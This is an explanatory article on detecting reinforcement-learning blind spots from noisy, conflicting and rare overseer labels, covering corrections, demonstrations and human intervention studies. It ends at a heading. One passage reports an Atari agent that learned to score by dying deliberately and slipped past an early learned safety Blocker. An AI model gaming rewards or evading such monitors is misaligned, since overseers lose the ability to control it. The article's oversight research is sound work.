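# Noisy, Conflicting and Rare Human Labels in Blind-Spot Detection

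## Blind spots and the feedback used to find them

A blind spot is a situation in which a machine agent acts confidently and wrongly because it cannot perceive the feature that distinguishes the situation from a harmless one. The problem is familiar in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to everything the program can perceive. Engineers often train the program in a simulator because practice in the real world can be expensive and dangerous, but the resulting policy does not account for anything the simulator leaves out. People can expose the resulting errors by watching the agent or by doing the task themselves, and the labels they produce can train a second program to predict where more errors lie.

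*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the problem with a driving agent whose simulator contained no emergency vehicles. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller version of the example, in which the agent encounters an ambulance on a real road. The agent has no feature for "emergency vehicle", so it registers the ambulance as a large white car and drives on when it should pull over and stop. More practice in the simulator cannot help, because the agent receives the same input in both cases. Changing the policy doesn't help much either, since an agent that learned to pull over for this input would pull over for every large white car. Methods that look for unusual inputs also fail here because the ambulance looks ordinary to the agent. The remaining option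 is to learn which inputs are risky and ask a person for help when one comes up.

In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless cars that their vehicles had blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters and had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke. These incidents resemble the ambulance example, but they don't prove that missing features were the cause. The letter gives no technical cause, and a car that perceives an ambulance may still handle it badly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues considered only missing features, but simulators also differ from reality in other ways. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists wrong values for mass and friction, and success tests that a robot passes in simulation although its work would not hold in a real fixture.

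### The formal definition

Two descriptions of the same moment are needed. The real-world state, *s*, contains everything that matters for choosing well. The agent observation, *o*, is what the agent perceives of that state. Several states can produce the same observation, as the white car and the ambulance do. The overseer is the person, or the program standing in for a person, who sees the true state and gives feedback on the agent's action. (The papers say "oracle", and the 2018 paper speaks of "simulator states" where the 2020 paper has agent observations.)

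The overseer's judgement takes the form of an acceptable function, A(*s*, *a*), which equals 0 if action *a* is acceptable in state *s* and 1 if it is unacceptable. The numbering runs against intuition: 1 is the alarm. Write π(*o*) for the action that the simulator-trained policy assigns to observation *o*. Then

*o* is a blind spot if there exists a real-world state *s* that produces *o* and for which A(*s*, π(*o*)) = 1.

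An observation that does not meet this condition is a safe observation. In the driving case, A(white car, drive on) = 0 and A(ambulance, drive on) = 1. The second value is enough to make the shared observation a blind spot.

The words "there exists" in the definition mean that frequency doesn't matter, so one ambulance among a thousand white cars is enough to make the observation a blind spot. Blind spots depend on the agent's policy because A is applied to the action the agent would choose, so a differently trained agent with identical sensors can have different ones. They also depend on the overseer's tolerance, which matters a good deal in the experiments.

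### What the agent collects and what it has to learn

Feedback comes as labels, each a 0 or a 1 for the agent's action in one visited state. There are two natural ways to get them. With corrections, the agent acts while the overseer watches. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* describes a person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car who takes the wheel only when the car drives badly. Taking the wheel counts as an unacceptable label, and leaving it alone counts as an acceptable one. With demonstrations, the overseer drives, and the agent compares what it would have done at each moment with what the overseer did. The label is acceptable if the two actions match and unacceptable if they differ.

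Demonstrations probably take less effort than corrections, since the overseer simply does the task instead of constantly monitoring the agent. But a correction applies directly to the agent's own action. Letting people take over also has a practical advantage, according to *Physical AI*, because human operators find it hard to say what a robot should have done in a state they are not controlling.

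Whichever method supplies the labels, the agent can only group them by its own observations, because it never perceives the underlying states. Each observation therefore collects a list of labels, which may contradict each other because different states can produce the same observation. With demonstrations, labels may also conflict because the agent and the overseer chose different actions that were both acceptable.

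Because the overseer's patience is limited, a label budget, *B*, sets the total number of labels available. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used as few as 250 demonstration labels in one test and as many as 50,000 in another. A program can easily produce 50,000 labels, but a person judging one action per second would need almost fourteen hours.

The agent has to learn a blind-spot model, M = {C, *t*}, from this material. C is a classifier that returns the probability that an agent observation is a blind spot, and *t* is the threshold above which the agent treats it as one. When the agent is acting in the real world and the probability exceeds *t*, it stops and asks the overseer for an action.

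C has to make predictions for observations that nobody has labelled, which it can do only if blind spots correlate with features that the agent perceives. The driving agent has no feature for emergency vehicles, but it does perceive size and colour, and ambulances tend to be large and of certain colours. If a hazard were unrelated to anything the agent could perceive, labels from visited observations would provide no information about the rest.

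The method runs in five stages:

1. Collect labels from the overseer.
2. Aggregate them. For each visited observation, an algorithm called Dawid–Skene turns the list of labels into one estimated class, blind spot or safe, with a degree of confidence.
3. Train C on those estimates.
4. Set the threshold *t*.
5. Score the finished detector against the true list of blind spots.

The last stage is possible because the experimenters built the "real world" themselves and could compute the list, which nobody has for an actual road.

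### Two games with a hidden hazard

That "real world" was a modified video game. Both papers used the same two games, and in each game the agent trained on one version and then played another, which contained something it could not perceive.

In Catcher, fruit falls straight down the screen, and the agent can move a paddle left or right along the bottom or keep it still. The agent perceives three numbers: the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions. The common version, in the PyGame Learning Environment, a collection of small games for testing agents, gives a reward of +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead used a reward that grew as the paddle came closer to the fruit horizontally, so the trained agent moves toward a position directly under the fruit.

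The "real" version leaves the left half of the screen unchanged, but on the right half the falling fruit is sometimes bad. The agent cannot tell bad fruit from good. Bad fruit reverses the reward, so that it grows with the paddle's distance from the fruit, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly beneath it. Suppose the paddle is one step to the left of a fruit on the right half. The agent moves right, which is the best move if the fruit is good and the worst if it is bad, so the observation is a blind spot. The same arrangement on the left half is safe.

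In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes by either flapping upwards or doing nothing and falling. It perceives the heights of the top pipe, the bottom pipe and the bird, the bird's velocity, and its distance from the pipes. In training, the agent earns 10 points for each pipe passed, loses 10 for a crash and gets a bonus of 0.1 whenever it flies above a certain height, so it learns to stay high and swoop down into low gaps. In the real version, pipes are either steel or copper, but the agent cannot tell which. Steel pipes behave as before. Copper pipes close to the ground let a heavy wind through, and the bird should approach them low. For these pipes, the agent gets the bonus for flying low and loses 100 points for flying high.

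Catcher satisfies the correlation assumption by design. Bad fruit falls only on the right, and the fruit's horizontal position is one of the three numbers the agent perceives. In Flappy Bird, the hazard is correlated with pipe height, which the agent also perceives. The games are therefore a fair test of whether the method can exploit such a correlation, but they do not show how often real hazards come with one.

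### The simulated overseer

No person gave a label in either study. The overseer was a program, built from a second agent that had trained on the real version of the game with every feature visible. That training yields a Q-value for each state and action, written Q(*s*, *a*): the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. If *a*\* is the best action in *s*, the cost of choosing *a* instead is

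ΔQ = Q(*s*, *a*\*) − Q(*s*, *a*).

The experimenters computed this gap for every state and action, sorted the gaps from the mildest mistake to the worst, and set a cutoff δ at some percentile *p*. The simulated overseer accepted an action if its gap was smaller than δ and objected otherwise. To give demonstrations, it played the game itself, and in the main experiments it always took the best action.

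A high percentile makes the overseer lenient, so it objects only to seriously worse actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues set *p* = 0.95 for Catcher and *p* = 0.7 for Flappy Bird. Their strict overseer used no percentile and accepted only the best action. In Catcher, a strict overseer objects to a step towards a bad fruit even from across the screen, while a lenient one objects only when the paddle is dangerously close. The 2020 paper's only justification for the two percentiles is that they give an intuitive standard for each game.

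The figure of 0.95 describes the list of all possible mistakes, including many that the trained agent would never make, so it does not imply that 5% of observations are blind spots. The strict and lenient conditions also involve different sets of errors, because the cutoff affects A, which is part of the definition of a blind spot. Changing the cutoff therefore changes the correct answers as well as the labels, so a detector's scores under the two overseers are for different problems.

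A simulated overseer of this kind is also implausibly good, because it applies one fixed standard instantly and without lapses in attention. Ramakrishnan and colleagues left tests with real users to future work and expected them to bring smaller samples and further kinds of noise. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, a later study by Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), did involve people, but it studied their own blind spots and did not have them label an agent's actions. Participants prepared dishes in a kitchen where salt and sugar were indistinguishable, and a program inferred what they could not perceive.

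A simulated overseer can be checked against real ones. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of correcting coding agents, compared its simulated user with five AI researchers at 790 points in their work. The researchers had made corrections at 357 of those points, where the simulated feedback recovered the preference behind the correction about two thirds of the time. Neither blind-spot paper makes such a comparison, so it is unknown how closely the Q-value overseer resembles a person watching the same game.

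### Rare blind spots and the scoring of a detector

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible observations, of which 50 are blind spots. The overseer gives 10 labels for each observation, so the budget is 10,000 labels. At a blind spot, the hidden hazard is present on 20% of visits, and the agent's action is acceptable on the other 80%.

The prior is the probability that an observation is a blind spot before anyone looks at its labels. Here it is 5%, because 50 of the 1,000 observations are blind spots. This uneven split is called class imbalance, and the labels are even more imbalanced. If the overseer gives corrections and never errs, the 950 safe observations receive 9,500 labels, all acceptable. The 50 blind spots receive 500 labels, of which about 100 are unacceptable, or about 1% of all 10,000 labels.

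Accuracy is not a useful measure when blind spots are rare. If 5% of observations are blind spots, a detector that calls every observation safe is right 95% of the time but finds no blind spots. Precision and recall are better measures. Precision is the share of flagged observations that are blind spots, and recall is the share of blind spots that the detector flags. If there are 50 blind spots and a detector flags 60 observations, 40 of which are blind spots, its precision is 40/60, or 0.67, and its recall is 40/50, or 0.80.

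Either one is easy to push up at the other's expense. Flagging all 1,000 observations gives a perfect recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The F1 score, which both blind-spot papers report, combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall. The detector that flags 60 observations scores 0.73, while the one that flags everything scores under 0.10, even though the ordinary average of the two is 0.53 for that detector.

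F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is hard to defend for an agent on the road, because driving past an ambulance (low recall) is worse than asking the overseer a needless question (low precision). Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that where errors do more harm than questions, one can choose a threshold that makes the agent ask more often.

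## How correct feedback produces conflicting labels

The simulated overseers in the Catcher and Flappy Bird experiments never made a mistake, so every conflict between their labels came from hidden states or from harmless differences between the agent's actions and theirs. Real people would also make mistakes, which would add to the conflicts from these two sources.

### Labels from different states

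The overseer's judgement produces a pair (*s*, *l*), where *l* = A(*s*, π(*o*)) is the label, but the agent can store only (*o*, *l*). Suppose the driving agent meets five large white vehicles, and the fourth is an ambulance. The overseer records car 0, car 0, car 0, ambulance 1, car 0, which is consistent. The agent records the same observation five times, with the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state-representation noise, although every label is correct for its own state. The error arises when the agent treats a label for one state as a label for the whole observation. A more careful overseer or a second one would not remove the conflict, which disappears only if the agent gains a feature that separates the states.

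### Why one 1 outweighs many 0s

Under direct feedback, where the overseer judges the agent's own action, a single label of 1 proves that the observation is a blind spot, because the definition requires only one bad state and the label comes from one. A label of 0 shows only that one state behind the observation is harmless. Other states behind it could still be bad, so no number of 0s proves that the observation is safe.

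In the running example there are 50 blind spots with 10 labels each, and the hazard is present on 20% of visits. If the visits are independent, all ten labels at a blind spot are 0 with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. About 5 of the 50 blind spots are therefore expected to have the same labels as a safe observation. Reducing that expected number below one takes 18 labels per observation, or 18,000 in all.

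A run of 0s is still evidence, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the agent can use the number of 0s to judge how likely a blind spot is. With a prior of 5%, the probability that an observation is a blind spot after ten 0s is

0.05 × 0.11 / (0.05 × 0.11 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.006.

That large drop depends on the 20% figure, which the agent does not know. If hazards were present on only 1% of visits to a blind spot, ten 0s would lower the probability from 5% to about 4.5%.

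Surgeons face the same problem when they have not yet seen a particular complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended taking about 3/*n* as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for an event's true rate after *n* operations without it, for *n* above 30. The limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*. A thousand visits without an objection are therefore compatible with a hazard on about three visits per thousand.

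Both calculations assume that visits are independent. This is reasonable in Catcher, where a falling fruit passes each height once, so repeated labels for one observation come from different fruits. But a car waiting behind the same white van at a red light could collect dozens of 0s that together provide little more evidence than one.

Ecologists have a method for this kind of one-sided evidence. A species can be present at a site but go undetected, which *The Bees among Us*, a study of solitary bees, calls false absence. Ecologists use repeated surveys to estimate the share of sites that the species occupies and the chance of detecting it. Sites with both detections and non-detections are useful because they show how often a survey misses a species that is there. Blind spots with mixed labels can likewise be used to estimate how many blind spots have never been labeled 1, though not which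 observations these are. The Dawid–Skene method estimates similar quantities, and under direct feedback it can incorporate the fact that safe observations never receive a 1.

The proof from a single 1 holds only if the agent did what its policy prescribes. If the agent sometimes slips, the overseer may be objecting to the slip. In their 2021 work on representational errors, Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated a colour-blind agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a 10-by-10 grid. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version of their inference program that allowed for only 1% random actions wrongly inferred that there were other features the agent could not see. The definition of a blind spot avoids this difficulty because it concerns only π(*o*), the action that the policy assigns.

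### Differences that are not errors

If the agent's action matches the overseer's in a demonstration, it is reliably acceptable, since the overseer's action is acceptable. The agent records a mismatch as a 1, but its action may still be acceptable, because a state can have several acceptable actions. The resulting false 1s are called action-mismatch noise.

For example, a lenient overseer might be playing Catcher when a bad fruit falls on the right half of the screen, with the paddle still far to its left. The overseer steps left, away from the fruit, while the agent would have stepped right. The agent records a 1, even though the lenient overseer would have accepted a step to the right at this distance. When the fruit is good, both step right and the agent records a 0. The agent therefore collects a mixture of 0s and 1s for this safe observation, as it does for a blind spot.

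The false 1s can outnumber the true ones. Suppose 100 of the 950 safe observations in the running example are of this kind, with a bad fruit on 20% of visits. They produce about 200 false 1s, while the blind spots produce about 100 true ones. A detector that flagged every observation with at least one 1 would catch about 45 blind spots but also flag about 89 safe observations, so its precision would be about one third.

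Other safe observations have no mismatches. On the left half of the Catcher screen, the game is the same as in training, so an optimal agent and an optimal overseer always agree. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the safe observations therefore formed two clusters, one with only 0s and one with mixed labels. They also tried an agent that they had stopped training early. In many safe observations, this agent always chose an acceptable but second-best action while the overseer always chose the best one, so these observations received only 1s.

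Wildlife surveys have a similar problem with false detections. *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species*, a survey of pikas (small mountain mammals), put the average misidentification rate for pika calls at 4.3%. Ignoring false detections raised the estimated occupancy by 9%. The false detections most likely occurred because surveyors correctly heard a pika that was outside the site. A mismatch label goes wrong in much the same way when the agent and the overseer really did differ, but the difference was not evidence of a blind spot.

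A lenient overseer makes action-mismatch noise worse and blind spots rarer because it accepts more of the agent's suboptimal actions. Suppose the agent's action differs from the overseer's in three states, each behind a different observation, and is worse by 1, 4 and 90 points. The demonstrator always plays the best action, so the agent records a label of 1 in all three states, regardless of the overseer's tolerance. A strict overseer finds all three actions unacceptable, so all three labels are true. A lenient overseer with a cutoff of 50 points finds only the third action unacceptable, so two of the labels are false and two of the three observations are no longer blind spots on this evidence.

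### Five ways to collect labels

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five types of feedback, which differ in how the agent reaches a state and how it gets the label.

With corrections, the overseer also names an alternative action at each interruption, and the agent then continues on its own (Ramakrishnan et al., 2018). Because silence counts as approval, most of the 0s come from the overseer doing nothing. Counting silence as approval is safe when the overseer is a program that monitors the agent constantly.

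Demonstrations with review begin like demonstrations scored by mismatch, but afterwards the agent asks the overseer about every state where their actions differed. Each answer either changes a doubtful 1 to a 0 or confirms it. Review removes action-mismatch noise, so a single 1 is proof again, but a human overseer would have to answer the questions as well as do the task.

The remaining two types use states drawn at random, as an experimental control. In one, the overseer judges the agent's action directly, and in the other the agent compares its action with the overseer's. A simulator can place a game in any state, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that a person would not give feedback this way.

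| Feedback type (the papers' abbreviation) | How states arise | State-representation noise | Action-mismatch noise | Sampling bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections (C) | Agent acts, overseer interrupts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demonstrations scored by mismatch (D-AM) | Overseer acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations with review (D-A) | Overseer acts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random states, direct labels (R-A) | Random draw | Yes | No | No |
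| Random states, mismatch labels (R-AM) | Random draw | Yes | Yes | No |

Every type of feedback has state-representation noise because the agent's features are the same throughout. With sampling bias, someone's behaviour determines which states receive labels, so some blind spots may get none. States along one run of a game are also correlated, whereas standard classifier training methods assume independent examples.

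The five types of feedback allow fairly clean comparisons. The two random types differ only in whether they have action-mismatch noise, as do the two kinds of demonstration. Corrections and reviewed demonstrations both use direct judgements, so a difference in their results comes from the different states that the agent and the overseer visited. Ramakrishnan and colleagues considered corrections the most informative feedback and demonstrations scored by mismatch the hardest to learn from, because those demonstrations have both kinds of noise as well as the bias.

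### How this differs from ordinary label error

Majority voting can miss blind spots even when feedback is direct and nobody makes a mistake. When several people judge whether the same photograph shows a cat, and most of them are usually right, the majority becomes more reliable as more people vote. A blind-spot label instead describes one visit, and the hazard may be present on only some visits. If it is present on 20% of them, most of the correct labels are 0. With ten labels, the chance that 1s form a majority is about 0.6%, so majority voting would be expected to find fewer than one of the 50 blind spots. Collecting many more labels would make a majority of 1s even less likely.

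The true class of an observation is the largest label among all the states behind it:

B(*o*) = max A(*s*, π(*o*)), taken over every state *s* that produces *o*.

B(*o*) is 1 for a blind spot and 0 for a safe observation. Multiple-instance learning, a well-studied problem in machine learning, uses the same rule. Each example is a "bag" of instances, and in the standard version a bag is positive if at least one instance is positive. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, trace the problem to drug design. A molecule can take several shapes, and chemists count it as positive if any shape binds to a target site, but the experiment does not show which one did. Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, repeat a simpler example in which a keychain is useful if any key on it opens a locked door. They stress that the rule is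 asymmetric, so swapping "positive" and "negative" changes its meaning. For blind spots, the observation corresponds to the keychain, each state to a key, and a state where the action is unacceptable to a key that opens the door.

A multiple-instance learner has the instances in each bag and the bag's label, but no labels for the instances. The blind-spot agent has labels for individual states, but it doesn't know what the states are or how many there are, and it has no label for whether the observation as a whole is a blind spot. Sabato and Tishby proved that the number of labelled bags a learner needs grows only slowly with bag size, but their result doesn't apply directly to blind-spot detection because it requires bag labels.

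The connection with one-sided noise is closer. Sabato and Tishby cite a 1998 theorem by Blum and Kalai that learning from bags of independent instances is as easy as learning from single instances whose labels are wrong in only one direction. The errors go in one direction because every instance in a negative bag is negative, while an instance in a positive bag may be either. With direct feedback on blind spots, the errors go in the opposite direction. If the agent copies a state's label to the whole observation, a 1 is always right, but a 0 may be wrong.

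Sabato and Tishby also note that labels for bags do not, in general, allow a learner to classify the instances inside them. A blind-spot detector has a similar limit. Even when it correctly flags the observation shared by the ambulance and the white car, the agent cannot tell which of the two it is facing. It has to ask the overseer every time it sees that observation, and in the running example four out of five questions are unnecessary.

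### Ignoring how often the hazard appears

Let *r*(*o*) be the share of visits to an observation on which the agent's action is unacceptable. The definition depends only on whether *r*(*o*) is above zero, but unacceptable actions are much easier to detect when *r*(*o*) is high. Five direct labels give a better than 95% chance of at least one label of 1 when *r*(*o*) is 0.5, but reaching 95% takes about 3,000 labels when *r*(*o*) is 0.001.

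They also call for different behaviour. If the overseer's help always prevents the error, asking is worthwhile when *r* times the harm from the error exceeds the burden of asking. At *r* = 0.5 the error has to be more than twice as bad as asking, and at *r* = 0.001 more than a thousand times as bad. Blocking an ambulance may well be that bad, but plenty of lesser mistakes would not be. The yes-or-no label also discards severity, since every action beyond the overseer's cutoff counts equally. For future work, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested graded ratings from the overseer and an agent that weighs the harm from a mistake against the burden of asking.

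Some multiple-instance learning rules take frequency into account. Foulds and Frank describe a threshold-based rule, under which a bag needs at least a set number of positive instances, and a collective rule, which treats the bag as a sample from a larger population and averages over its instances. Applied to blind spots, the collective rule would estimate *r*(*o*) from the average label. Sabato and Tishby analyse a family of functions that runs from the average to the maximum as an exponent *p* increases. For labels of 0 and 1, the function reduces to *r*^(1/*p*) when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With *p* = 1, the frequent hazard scores 0.5 and the rare one 0.001. With *p* = 3, they score about 0.79 and 0.1, so the rare hazard counts for much more than it does under the average, but still less than the frequent one.

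There is still good reason to keep the "at least one" rule, because *r*(*o*) depends on where the agent is as well as on its policy and features. A car near a hospital meets more ambulances than one on country roads, so an observation could meet a 5% threshold in one place but not the other. Under the existing definition, it is a blind spot in both places if an ambulance can appear in both.

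## Mistakes, delays and gaps in labels given by people

Unlike the simulated overseer, a person supervising the agent may look away, react late, become stricter or more lenient during a session, or step in when nothing is wrong. Some of these errors produce false 0s (unacceptable actions labeled acceptable), and others produce false 1s (acceptable actions labeled unacceptable).

| Human error | Effect with corrections | Effect with demonstrations |
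|---|---|---|
| Reacting late | False 0 where the agent went wrong, often a false 1 where the overseer took over | The same, because the overseer's own action comes late |
| Lapse of attention | False 0 | False 1 if the agent would have acted correctly, false 0 if it would have made the same mistake |
| Stricter standard than agreed | False 1 | None directly, since the label depends only on whether the actions match |
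| More lenient standard than agreed | False 0 | None directly |
| Needless intervention | False 1 | Does not arise |
| Silence for reasons other than approval | False 0 | Does not arise |

When the two error rates are equal, false 1s far outnumber false 0s. In the running example, an overseer giving corrections produces about 100 true 1s among 10,000 labels. An overseer who misses 1% of unacceptable actions and interrupts 1% of acceptable ones loses one true 1 and adds 99 false 1s, about as many as the true ones. Under direct feedback, each false 1 would be treated as proof of a blind spot.

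### Two researchers watching Atari games

Labelling mistakes already mattered in an experiment that predates the blind-spot papers. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn Atari games without ever taking a catastrophic action. Two of the authors, acting as overseers, watched an untrained agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. The agent was not allowed to bring its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate the overseers' decisions and then took their place.

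In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations. Collecting 120 examples of catastrophes therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, its attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculated that collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. The overseer would also have had to watch for about 22 hours between attempts, and few people could stay alert that long. An agent with a blind spot doesn't learn to avoid its mistake, so the wait depends on how often the hazard occurs.

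The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders but not in Road Runner, where the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. After 16 million frames it learned to do this by waiting in the top right corner for the Coyote to catch it, which an early Blocker did not recognise. The researchers then went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers do not say how many labels they changed or in which direction, and this is only one before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that a few human mistakes can lead to many more catastrophes.

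Conditions were also unusually good. The overseers had chosen the rules themselves, they saw each action before the agent carried it out, and they picked catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert. The Blocker received the colour image of the game, so no states were hidden from it, and the wrong labels were simply human error. Of the experiments with human labels described here, this one comes closest to testing a blind-spot detector. Neither the blind-spot papers of 2018 to 2021 nor the 2025 and 2026 studies of human interventions discussed below include a detector trained on people's labels of an agent's actions.

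### Late takeovers

Suppose the driving agent passes an ambulance without pulling over, and the person in the driver's seat takes the wheel two seconds later, when the road ahead is empty. Because of the delay, the agent records a false 0 for the large white vehicle, which removes evidence of a real blind spot, and a false 1 for the empty road, which adds evidence of a blind spot that does not exist.

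A delayed label does less harm when neighbouring observations share a hazard. In Catcher, an agent one step to the left of a bad fruit moves beneath it and then stays there. An overseer who objects one step late puts the label 1 on the second observation, which is also a blind spot, so only the label 0 on the first is false.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had an unstated number of human experts supervise a car in a two-dimensional driving simulator. The experts sometimes intervened late without being asked to, either because they failed to react in time or because they saw the car drifting and waited to see whether it would recover. In some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash. To measure the effect of delay, the researchers used a simulated expert and a humanoid figure learning to move, with training sets of equal size.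 The average reward was 4,165 after training on prompt interventions and 3,343 after training on late ones, and roughly three times as many runs ended in failure with the late ones.

One might try marking every step shortly before a takeover as bad. Zhu and colleagues tried this with a window of 30 steps and it worked poorly, probably because the window held good steps as well as bad ones. Their own method compares whole stretches of driving. After a takeover, the expert rates how late it came on a four-point scale, from a minor slip to a crash that has already happened. The program then learns a cost for each combination of state and action. If two stretches have total costs *C*₁ and *C*₂, the modelled probability that the first is the worse one is

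e^*C*₁ / (e^*C*₁ + e^*C*₂).

Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 0.88. Training raises the cost of stretches that ended in a takeover relative to stretches that an equally tolerant or stricter overseer let pass without one. Steps common in both kinds of stretch cannot explain the difference, so training assigns the extra cost to steps typical of the interrupted ones.

On a four-lane highway, with more than 2,200 interventions, 34% of test runs under this method ended in a crash or a similar failure, compared with 85% for an agent that only imitated the experts' corrections. Failures rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the experts' lateness ratings with rougher preset values, so even ratings from one to four were useful.

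The method would probably handle blind spots poorly. The observation "large white vehicle" appears in many quiet stretches and only a few interrupted ones, because most large white vehicles are not ambulances. Comparing stretches would therefore tend to mark as safe an observation that the detector should flag. Zhu and colleagues could let quiet stretches count in a step's favour because they assumed the agent perceives whatever made the step bad.

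### What prompts people to intervene

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people, like the simulated overseer, object when an action is worse than the best one by more than a cutoff. Eight people experienced in operating robots remotely each supervised a robot arm as it learned three simulated tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers had trained a reference program for each task, so they could estimate the value of every action.

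The gap in value between the robot's current action and the best available one was about the same when people took over as when they did not. In held-out data, a rule that used this gap to predict takeovers caught 45% of them, but only 11% of the takeovers it predicted happened. Random guessing at the human takeover rate would have been right 8% of the time. The overseer in the blind-spot experiments follows the same sort of rule, so this is direct evidence that such an overseer is a poor model of when people object, at least for robot arms.

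Lack of progress was a better predictor of takeovers. Progress over the last *k* steps is the current V(*s*) minus its value *k* steps ago, where V(*s*) is the value of a state under the best possible play. People tended to take over when progress was small or negative. A rule based on progress caught 61% of takeovers, and 17.5% of its predictions were right, which still leaves most human decisions unexplained. The participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or getting nowhere. If Teegavarapu and colleagues told them to do this, the result partly reflects the instructions.

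If people do respond to progress, a takeover reflects their judgment of several steps. The agent assigns the resulting label of 1 to the last of these steps, where its action may be perfectly good. This can happen even when the person reacts instantly.

The same recordings give some idea of how often people intervene unnecessarily. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Some of the other corrections may still have been needed, because a person can rightly see that the robot is in trouble and then steer it badly. But some participants probably intervened because the robot had chosen a different good solution, such as grasping an object from the left when they would have grasped it from the right. Such interventions add action-mismatch noise to corrections, which are supposed to be free of it.

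### What silence means

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat an overseer's silence as information about how good the robot's action was, and they model when it occurs. In their model, a person takes over with probability

Φ(Q(*s*, *a*ₕ) − Q̄ − *c*),

where *a*ₕ is the action the person would take, Q̄ is the average value they expect from the robot's action, and *c* is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the person's action is better by 0.5. If intervening costs no effort, the probability of a takeover is 0.69. If *c* is 2, it is 0.07. The same mistake therefore goes unreported most of the time when taking over is a nuisance, and the agent records false 0s even though the person was paying attention.

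In this set-up, the person decides before seeing the robot's action, so Q̄ refers to what they expect the robot to do. If they wrongly expect a mistake, they create a false 1. If they correctly expect one, they prevent it, and the robot may then never reach the state where it would have gone wrong, which leaves a gap in the data.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten participants, who supervised a real robot arm as it fitted a block through a hole. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a baseline that always predicted silence. But the participants intervened at 30–40% of time steps because the robot was still bad at the task. People watching a competent agent with rare blind spots would have far less to correct, and their silence may mean something different. *MILE* also notes that people may let a robot fail in a recoverable way before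 they take control, but its model leaves this out. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that people who trust a competent robot will expect it to recover until it is too late to correct it. If so, people would give good agents more false 0s than poor ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of treating silence as approval when people take over late. They adapted an earlier method so that it counted every step as good except the 30 before a takeover. On the highway, the resulting agent drove the fastest of all but failed in every test run. At a roundabout, it failed in 30% of runs, compared with 36% for plain imitation, so treating silence as approval is not always harmful.

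Some people do not intend silence as approval. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports user studies in which people trained a program with rewards and punishments, using various strategies. Some trainers give no feedback when an action is right, and others give none when it is wrong. For corrections, instructions can define in advance what silence means, but they can't show whether a silent overseer approved, hesitated or looked away.

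### Standards that change

An overseer's standard may also shift. If a person starts the session lenient and becomes stricter after a near miss, the agent receives a 0 and later a 1 for the same action in the same state. More labels will not settle which label is false, because that depends on the cutoff that defines the acceptable function. Two people with different cutoffs produce the same kind of conflict.

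None of the intervention studies above reports how often two people disagreed about the same moment. In *Q-OIL*, each participant supervised a separate run, so the differences between participants reflect a mix of their standards, their skill and what their robot happened to do.

Attention also changes over time. In *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024) describe label errors with a table that gives, for each time *t*, the chance of recording label *j* when the true label is *i*. Suppose an overseer misses 10% of unacceptable actions in the first hour and 40% in the third. A program that assumes a constant 25% will give too little weight to the early 0s and too much to the late ones. In their experiments, methods that assumed constant noise did worse than methods that estimated how it changed. Nagaraj and colleagues also argue that labels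 recorded close together tend to be wrong together, as they would be during a lapse of attention. Their work covers sequences such as health surveys and records from wearable devices, not the supervision of an agent.

### A helper with blind spots of their own

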